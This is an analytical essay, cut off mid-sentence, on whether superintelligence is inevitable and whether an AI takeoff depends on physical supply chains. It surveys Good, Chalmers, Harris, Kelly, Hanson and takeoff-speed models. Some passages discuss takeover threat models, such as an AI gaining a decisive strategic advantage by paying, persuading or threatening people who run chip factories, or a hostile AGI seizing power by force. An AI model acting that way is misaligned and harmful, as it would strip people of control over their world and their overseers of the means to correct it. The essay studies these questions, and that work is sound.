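# Is superintelligence inevitable, and must a takeoff also control physical supply chains?

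## What is claimed and what the terms mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most people who debate the subject use his definition, nearly always to refer to machines. Some of them think such machines are inevitable, and that the last stage of their development will be very short once AI systems do the work of improving AI. Critics reply that power over the world also requires chips, energy, materials, machines and labour, and that these grow slowly however intelligent the planner is.

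Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that machines will surpass humans, that this will happen suddenly, and that whoever is far more intelligent than everyone else will soon control the physical world. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected an AI revolution without a sudden jump. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he had in mind something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which various people improve various technologies over decades or centuries.

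It is also easy to describe a sudden passage to superintelligence that brings no control over the physical world. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines accelerating AI progress from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Factories don't limit the speed of such an explosion, but when it ends, the world has one or more superintelligent AIs and roughly the same power stations, robots and mines as a few months before. It takes a further argument to show that those AIs would gain control of the physical world. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, suspects that many people now disagree about this step. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she describes sceptics who expect human-level AI very soon but a transformed world very late.

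### AGI, takeoff and self-improvement

The discussion usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), an economic study, counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second, but not the manual work. An AI could therefore be an AGI in this sense without being able to repair a pipe.

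Davidson estimated that rented chips could match the computing of a human brain for about $10 an hour, though this relies on a very rough figure for how much a brain computes. He therefore expected AI to undercut people on price at any task it could do. But he cautioned that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and the supply of chips would then determine how many AIs anyone could run.

Many people use the term AGI more loosely. On a podcast run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel whose moderator asked whether AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but she did not. She thinks the concept has become watered down as it has spread. This affects estimates of takeoff speed, because someone who counts a weaker system as AGI will date its arrival earlier and so estimate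 a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence.

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, which is too short for institutions to respond. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that writers use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably. They often use "discontinuous takeoff" the same way, but that term refers to whether the progress surprises people, not how long it takes. A takeoff could follow a smooth curve that forecasters had predicted and still be over in a month.

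Most people think a hard takeoff would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A partial form of this exists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that AI systems had become good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development, and so to speed up the people who work on it (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). The Anthropic Institute, in a text that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and both statements come from one company with a stake in the matter. The Institute's text associates *full* recursive self-improvement with systems that build their own successors entirely, which are further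 off.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how hard each further step is. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. If the AI itself supplies the effort, optimization power is cI, where I is intelligence and c is a constant. If recalcitrance stays at a constant R, then dI/dt = cI/R, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every (R/c) × ln 2 units of time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last. So self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff. Anyone predicting one also has to argue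 that improvements don't get harder too quickly, and if an improvement needs new chips, the wait for them is part of the difficulty.

### How to time a takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, so an eight-month takeoff is fast by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's. They also allow a takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work.

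Definitions of takeoff also start at different points, so two forecasters could agree on every date and still report very different speeds. Davidson's preferred measure runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Bostrom counts from AGI to superintelligence. If AI reached the 20% mark in 2028, the 100% mark (taken here as AGI) in 2033 and superintelligence in 2034, the takeoff would last five years by Davidson's measure and one year by Bostrom's.

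Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone built AGI itself, and that the worse version would already change the world radically.

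Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and the quickest doubling in Davidson's table of past world output took 15 years. A takeoff that fails the test also has little precedent. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output going back into prehistory for doublings with no earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and none in the last five thousand years. Estimates for those early millennia are thin, and rarity in the past doesn't rule out such a takeoff under new conditions.

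*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this test can label a takeoff fast even if AI grows at a steady pace, because AI may be too small to show up in world output until it makes up nearly all of it. In an invented economy, the AI-driven part starts at 0.1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. After four and a half years, total output is up by only about 70%, and it then begins to double within a single year. Output has not doubled over any four-year period before that, so the takeoff counts as fast, though the AI sector's growth rate never changed. If that sector had tripled each year instead, the takeoff would have counted as slow.

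### Capability and impact

Bostrom measures the speed of a takeoff by what machines can do, while Christiano measures it by world economic output. Davidson calls these capability takeoff and impact takeoff, and they can happen at different speeds.

Suppose that human engineers need two years to design a better chip, and that a factory needs two more to get ready to make it. If an AI does the design in a day, design becomes about 730 times faster, which is a capability takeoff. But the factory still needs two years, so a generation of chips takes two years and a day instead of four years, and better chips arrive only about twice as often. For the impact to speed up as much as the design did, the AI would also have to shorten the factory's two years, or improve the software on existing chips so much that the wait stops mattering. Most of the dispute over speed is about how far either of these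 is possible.

Davidson builds the same idea into his growth model, which assumes that even unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. The ceiling rises as soon as either one grows. He also describes the opposite case, in which the impact is more sudden than the advance in capability. For example, regulation might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with hostile aims takes over by force. Output figures would give no warning in that case, and Davidson regards them as a lagging indicator in general.

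Cotra prefers a measure that is closer to the physical world than intelligence and gives earlier warning than output. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the fast view, these fields hardly advance during the software explosion, then gain centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but the loop requires physically automating everything AI runs on, so the world takes years to transform. Someone who thinks factories matter a great deal can therefore still expect an unrecognisable world within a decade of AGI. Many sceptics expect neither kind of takeoff.

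### The supply-chain critique

People often use the phrase "bits and atoms" as shorthand for the dispute. Bits are information, such as a program or a chip design, which can be copied in seconds at almost no cost. Atoms are physical things that somebody has to mine, manufacture, ship and install. Theo Saville, who writes about the machining industry, complains that AI companies have planned their future only in terms of bits. He argues that the intelligence explosion depends on a supply chain that uses computer-controlled machine tools, and that too few people can operate them (Saville (2026)).

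A supply chain is the sequence of firms, materials and machines needed to make a finished product. For an advanced AI chip, it begins with quartz, which some companies refine into very pure silicon and others slice into wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints billions of transistors on each wafer in hundreds of steps that take months. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the finest patterns, and it depends on parts from its own suppliers. Another plant joins the finished chip to memory chips, and a data centre houses, cools and powers the result. Most of these stages need equipment that has its own supply chain, and all of them need people.

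The supply-chain critique is the view that intelligence alone cannot dominate the world, because dominance requires controlling physical supply chains or replacing them. It has two versions. The speed version holds that physical limits slow a takeoff. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that nobody can make much more of one high-end product without making more of every component that goes into it. Its example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. This is weak evidence about AI, because much of that delay comes from people planning and approving, and the article itself blames slowness on whatever people have to do. Those who believe in an industrial explosion, where automated factories and robots build more of themselves, expect that the process will no longer need those people. The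 point about components is stronger, since it would apply to robots too.

The power version is the claim that an AI without its own physical base cannot take power, or cannot keep it. Power here means what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* glosses as a position in which humans can no longer prevent the AI from doing as it wishes. An AI whose chips depend on human miners, technicians and power engineers seems badly placed to reach that position. Cotra explained to Collier, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, that a self-sufficient AI has enough mines, fabs, factories and robots to keep itself running and growing without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone tomorrow. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI.

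Evidence for one version often doesn't support the other. If a new fab takes years to build no matter who plans it, that supports the speed version, but an AI might still gain power during those years by paying, persuading or threatening the people who run existing fabs. If AI will depend on human physical labor for decades, that supports the power version, but growth could still be very fast if people willingly build whatever it designs.

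Philosophical argument can bear on whether machines will surpass people at all. Economic models, with data where there are any, can show how much a shortage of chips or machines would slow the process if the models' assumptions hold. Industrial accounts and supply chain records can show, in numbers, how fast people have built things so far. Takeover scenarios can test whether there is a route to power that doesn't go through factories. Forecasts can only show what informed people believe.

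## Philosophical arguments that machines will inevitably surpass humans

People who call superintelligence inevitable can mean three things. Some mean that the laws of physics allow it and somebody will probably build it eventually. Others mean that it will come about unless a war, a disaster or a deliberate decision stops it. The strongest claim is that nobody can prevent it, however hard governments try. The best-known arguments, by I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Sam Harris, make a fair case for the second claim. They don't establish the third, which needs a separate argument about competition between companies and states.

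### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993).

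Much of this is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at machine design. Good still needed evidence that someone would build such a machine. He thought someone probably would before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks better, since the leading AI systems are now neural networks.

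Good's "unquestionably" is too strong in any case. He compared his machine with any one person, but designing modern computers takes large teams, which need laboratories and factories to test their designs. By Bostrom's equation, even a machine that outperformed those teams would not set off an intelligence explosion if recalcitrance rose too quickly.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, and he qualifies each with the words "absent defeaters", or roughly "unless something prevents it":

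1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A takeoff could therefore last several decades after roughly human-level AI, and his conclusion would still be true. He thought it reasonable to expect the later steps within years, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

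Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such an emulation would be an AI. The first claim is empirical, and Chalmers thinks the evidence favours it but doesn't regard it as entirely settled. The second is a forecast about technology. The third is a matter of definition, because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. This lets him set aside the objection that a program might behave intelligently without understanding anything or being conscious.

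His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is also partly empirical, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to reproduce.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Having children is a reliable way to create human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

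The third premise is the most questionable. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines improve forever without ever becoming more than about 21% more intelligent than their first designers.

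Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts that they will set in so early. He points out that Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. One example is weak evidence, especially as other people were designing computers at about the same time. The proportionality thesis is a claim about how hard research becomes, so nobody can settle it without data.

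### What counts as a defeater

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and criticized it in a post carried by IEET, a technology ethics institute. He objected that Chalmers never defined intelligence and qualified every line with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way.

In the published paper, Chalmers limits defeaters to whatever stops intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create other intelligent systems. If the word covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivial. Disasters, lack of interest and active prevention all count as defeaters, but diminishing returns don't, because they would mean that the systems lacked the capacity.

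A shortage of chips or energy is harder to classify. Chalmers notes that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He also observes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI+. He gives no figures for this. A supply-chain critic can therefore accept nearly all of his reasoning and still reject the timing, by arguing that shortages would come early and last a long time.

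Pigliucci's objection about intelligence is stronger, but Chalmers avoids it by replacing intelligence with two capacities. The first must be self-amplifying, as programming ability might be if better programmers can create still better programmers. The second can be any capacity people care about, as long as it increases when the first increases enough. If both conditions hold, both capacities explode, whether or not anything counts as "intelligence".

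This version also makes it clearer that the argument leaves open which other capacities would rise along with programming ability. Chalmers's examples of capacities people care about include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world, and the question has to be answered separately for each. The power version of the supply-chain critique amounts to the claim that the capacity to take over the world would not rise with programming ability, at least without factories.

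Chalmers concludes only that people should take an intelligence explosion very seriously. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will not want to take the next step toward more intelligent machines. Jesse Prinz (2013), a philosopher who replied to him, fairly sums up the argument as showing that AI++ is likely but not quite inevitable.

### Harris's three assumptions

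Harris (2016), a neuroscientist and philosopher, made a shorter and more confident case in his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He said that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is inevitable must find something wrong with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence.

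The assumption about information processing is empirical, and the evidence for it is good. Brains consist of atoms and have general intelligence, and machines already outperform people at many narrow tasks. Harris adds that any progress, however slow, will eventually be enough. This doesn't follow, because a runner who covers half the remaining distance every minute always makes progress but never reaches the finishing line. A method of building AI could level off below human ability in the same way. Even though much greater intelligence is physically possible, machines wouldn't reach it if nobody could find a method that worked.

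The claim that people will keep improving their machines is a forecast about human behaviour. Harris argues that intelligence is the most valuable resource people have, and that they badly want to cure diseases and understand their economies. He thinks that only something terrible enough to destroy civilisation could stop them permanently, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid, and he does not list a decision to stop. He made the same argument a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), where he wrote that people will go on producing better computers "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way". Chalmers, by contrast, thought that disinclination was the most likely obstacle.

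Harris supports the remaining assumption with a comparison. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more intelligent than most people, who are far more intelligent than chickens, and it would be odd if the scale stopped at von Neumann. This conjecture is reasonable, but Chalmers gives a better reason for it, which is that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit only recently.

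Harris argues that a machine could surpass people through speed alone. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. This speedup applies only to thinking. If the machine had to wait a week for the result of an experiment, the delay would be as long, relative to its thinking speed, as 20,000 years would be for the researchers.

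### The doubts of 2017

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that believers in superhuman AI had assumed five things without evidence: that AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence, that people can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He called the last assumption "thinkism", and it concerns what intelligence can achieve without experiments rather than whether machines will surpass people.

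Kelly's deepest objection is that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator outperforms people at arithmetic. He expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

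Kelly may well be right that intelligence has no single scale, but the case for superintelligence doesn't depend on one. If one system outperforms another in virtually every domain that anyone cares about, it doesn't matter that the domains can't be added up. Kelly still has to defend his further claim that no one machine will do everything better than people do. He supports it with an analogy to physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun people, outlift them and cut more precisely, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is true, though it may partly reflect a lack of demand for machines that combine such different abilities.

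Kelly's doubts about generality now look much weaker. He believed that engineering trade-offs would keep any mind that could do everything from doing any of it very well. Since then, companies have built single language models that translate, write software and work through mathematical problems, without engineers having to write a separate program for each task. This removes much of the reason for thinking that generality and high performance can't go together, though it doesn't prove that one system will surpass people at everything.

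Kelly had a stronger case in 2017 when he said there was no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially. The experts he asked told him they had no metric for intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known believer in exponential progress, wrote to him that each additional level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity. By that account, exponentially growing effort was producing only steady gains in ability.

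Harris could accept this because he relies only on continued progress. But Good's argument depends on machines that contribute to the effort, and in 2017 no machine did so to a significant degree. That has changed if Clark is right that AI can now automate a major component of AI research. In that case, the absence of evidence that Kelly pointed to is no longer a good reason to dismiss Good's argument.

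Kelly argues that silicon cannot produce very human-like thought because such thought requires very human-like tissue, and that having a child would be cheaper than building that tissue. This objection to copying human minds has little bearing on whether machines of a different kind could outperform them, and Kelly thinks that being different will be AI's chief asset. He also acknowledges that he could be wrong about all of this and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

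### Limits and diminishing returns

Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite, as temperature, space and speed are, and that its limit might be close to the human level. But Chalmers's argument still works with a limit, as long as it is high enough to allow AI++. Kelly's own examples count against a limit at the human level, because he agrees that machines already exceed people in certain dimensions.

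In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out infinite computation in a finite time, and therefore a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he thinks people would see an enormous transformation long before machines came near them. He adds that engineering difficulties could stop the process much earlier, and that the result might then be no more than another acceleration of economic growth.

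The argument for an explosion that Hutter finds most compelling concerns speed rather than intelligence. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs of human ability do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

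This assumes that every step in making a faster computer speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose instead that building and equipping a factory takes one of the original two years, and that this year can't be shortened. Each doubling then takes at least a year, however fast the researchers think. Ten doublings take about twelve years rather than just under four, and an infinite number of doublings no longer fits into a finite time. Computers still become a thousand times faster, but the explosion becomes steady exponential growth.

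Hutter recognises that somebody or something has to manufacture the hardware, and assumes that factory robots will do it. He distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. He considers the outward kind a threat to everyone outside it, because they would have to compete with the machines for resources. Both kinds need physical production as well as software.

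The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom assume rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence without enough support, given that good ideas tend to become harder to find and one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. His objection is well aimed, because the classic arguments have the least evidence for this premise, but it applies only to an intelligence explosion. If progress became very slow but never levelled off, machines could still surpass people, and Harris would have been wrong only about how soon it mattered.

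### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) went much further than these doubts in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They claimed to have proved mathematically that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish.

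The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. The proof links this task to a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. That problem is to decide, from a set of labelled strings of bits, whether a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

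If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could apply it to the strings and determine whether the labels were predictable by checking whether it found a program that beat guessing. That problem is intractable, so her method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between learning human behaviour and the problem proved intractable. The strings and labels in the intractable problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is far more structured. A person playing chess, for example, follows the rules. A method could therefore learn human behaviour but fail on arbitrary patterns, in which case it would not solve the intractable problem. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn *every* such pattern, which computer scientists have known in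 outline for decades.

He shows how much this matters by replacing the proof's examples of situations and behaviour with labelled photographs. The proof would need no other changes, and it would imply that no computer can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

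Van Rooij herself made a related qualification in a talk summarised by Neerlandistiek (2024), saying that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning system makes such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet succeeded in large part because their structure suited natural images.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it easy enough to learn, and nobody else has shown it either. He agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. But even a sound version of their theorem would leave other routes open, because it is about imitating people from examples. A chess program that learns by playing against itself, for instance, can beat every human without being able to predict what any of them would do.

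### Whether anyone could prevent it

None of this addresses whether people could stop the process if they wanted to. Harris says that there is "no brake to pull", but he supports this mainly by pointing out how much people want intelligent machines, which doesn't make it impossible to refrain from building them. Later in the talk he gives a stronger reason, which is that companies and governments are likely to believe they are in a race in which the winner gets the world, since a six-month lead with a machine a million times faster than people would be worth 500,000 years of work.

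Chalmers reports a similar argument from the US Military Academy at West Point, where he asked cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to create AI first.

The argument is that if one country stops and the others don't, it loses the race and the world gets superintelligence anyway. If the others do stop, it can win by carrying on. So each country carries on whatever it expects the others to do, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. This explains well why one country or company can't prevent superintelligence by stopping alone. To show that nobody can prevent it, one would also have to show that the competitors couldn't reach an agreement, or couldn't check that the others were keeping it. Harris must think there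 is some chance of such an agreement, because he ends by calling for a large research project on how to avoid an arms race.

The most forceful recent defenders of the claim are Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In 2025 they published the essay "The future of AI is already written". A reply on LessWrong, *human agency at stake*, identifies two theses in it: that people discover the tree of possible technologies rather than create it, and that they don't control their path through it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) summarises their practical advice as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". This advice suits Mechanize's business, though that doesn't make it wrong.

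The best evidence for their view comes from Kevin Kelly, who evidently believes that technologies in general are inevitable but that superhuman AI is a myth. In a chapter on convergence in *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) collected cases in which several people independently invented the same thing at about the same time. For example, at least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway. Once railways and electric motors existed, it seems somebody was bound to combine them. Kelly suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

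Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, so if one laboratory gives up on AGI, another will probably build it. But the inventors of the electric railway had access to the same components and hoped to sell to similar customers, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their example supports the view that a technology will be built by default once its components exist, but it isn't evidence of what happens when governments act together against one.

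Drago rejects the idea that technology determines everything and argues that people can still choose which kinds to develop first. Someone can also accept the determinism without sharing the Mechanize founders' optimism. *Water Above the Ocean*, another response to the founders, raises the concern that governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour would have less reason to look after them.

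Past attempts to hold back technologies have had mixed results. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their colleagues observed it until the following year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules and the work resumed. Most countries have joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Restraint has lasted longest with human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

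These cases refute the general claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, whereas a cloned baby gives it none. Hutter takes the sensible middle position that resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult, "but not impossible", and compares the task to slowing climate change. It is also hard to say what would count as success. Harris asks what could stop progress permanently, and by that standard even a ban that lasted a century would only be a delay, though most people who want to prevent superintelligence would be satisfied with a delay that long.

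Hutter expected the development of faster computers to be even harder to stop than AI research, but the opposite now seems more likely. Researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere and leave little trace, whereas the most advanced chips depend on ASML's lithography machines. Governments that agreed to slow AI down could start with those machines. The more a takeoff depends on physical supply chains, the more plausible it is that someone could prevent it.

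## The argument that intelligence cannot do without experiments, trade and factories

Robin Hanson wrote an early version of the supply-chain critique in 1999, and Kevin Kelly wrote another in 2008, both before the current AI industry existed. Both accepted that machines might one day be more intelligent than people. But Hanson doubted that any small group, however clever, could outgrow the rest of the world by itself, and Kelly doubted that any mind could make discoveries just by thinking.

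### Hanson on self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that people who predict dramatic futures tend to imagine too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, such as space colonies that import almost nothing. Small tribes lived that way for most of human history. Then towns, regions and finally countries specialised and traded, until a typical factory bought its parts and materials from all over the world. Specialists are so much better at their work that the savings far outweigh the cost of transport. Hanson thinks this division of labour made people rich and that they won't give it up.

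Hanson applied the idea to a "local singularity", in which one small group makes a sudden advance, uses it to make further advances, and grows until it can take over the world. This could happen only if progress in the group's field depended on nothing outside it, and if success in that field were enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet met this description. Chips didn't, because each improvement was harder than the last and engineers kept up only as a richer world could spend more on the problem.

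Hanson argued only that the parts of the economy would speed up together, which still allows for a fast takeoff of the whole world economy. He estimated that world output doubled every 200,000 years or so before farming, every thousand years before industry, and every fifteen years in the past century, and he thought another acceleration was quite possible.

His case is weakest where it depends on what people will choose. He grants that self-sufficiency is physically possible, and questions only whether anyone will think it worth the cost. A company that wants profits usually will not. But an AI that wanted power, or a government that feared an embargo, might accept a great loss of efficiency to be free of its suppliers. Several governments already subsidise domestic chip factories partly for this reason.

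Hanson also predicted that software would collectively be much smarter than people long before any single program could pass a Turing test by convincing someone in conversation that it is human. This looks wrong, since single language models can now do so in short conversations. But he was right about AI's dependence on others, since companies trained those models on the writing of millions of people and run them on chips that no country can make alone.

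### Kelly on experiments

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kelly asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answered "not much". He was responding to a story that believers in a sudden takeoff were telling at the time. In this story, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

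Kelly thought the takeoff story confused intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do experiments, and those have to wait for the cells to age. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but people still have to check them against real cells and particles. Kelly expected AI to speed up science significantly, but he didn't think the discoveries would be instant.

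Protein folding has since provided a partial test. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, without new experiments. This counts against Kelly's argument. But AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and its predictions did not quickly lead to self-assembling machines.

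*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, raises two questions: how much data a very intelligent mind would need, and whether it could speed up the experiments. On data, the reply points to inventions that could have come much sooner. The ancient Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. Craftsmen were grinding lenses more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. These examples make it plausible that existing data is enough for some new discoveries, though they don't show how many.

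The reply also gives a weaker example, a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels. It cites this as a sign that minds can reach correct conclusions from very little information. But the participants all already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they were matching the 42 pixels to a face they remembered. Someone who had never heard of him could not have worked out his face from the picture.

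*Think Twice* is more convincing about experiments. It proposes making them faster and smaller, running many at once and choosing them better. Its best example is a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also points out that innovation sped up during the Second World War, by a guessed factor of three or four, although physical processes were no faster. Kelly could accept that, since even a fourfold speedup is far from instant progress. The wartime projects also used enormous factories and workforces, so they are weak evidence that thinking alone was enough.

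A hypothetical example shows which of these methods matter most. Suppose developing a drug takes twenty rounds of research, each with one month of thinking and two months of experiments, for a total of five years. If an AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes forty months. Running a thousand experiments at once doesn't shorten each round. But if the AI chooses experiments so well, or learns so much from running them in parallel, that it needs only five rounds, the project takes ten months. So Kelly is right that faster thinking does little by itself, but the reply is right that better thinking could save a lot of time by reducing the number of rounds. The size of that reduction depends on the subject, and neither of them has data on it.

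### The critique as a list of premises

Taken together, the two essays suggest an argument with five premises:

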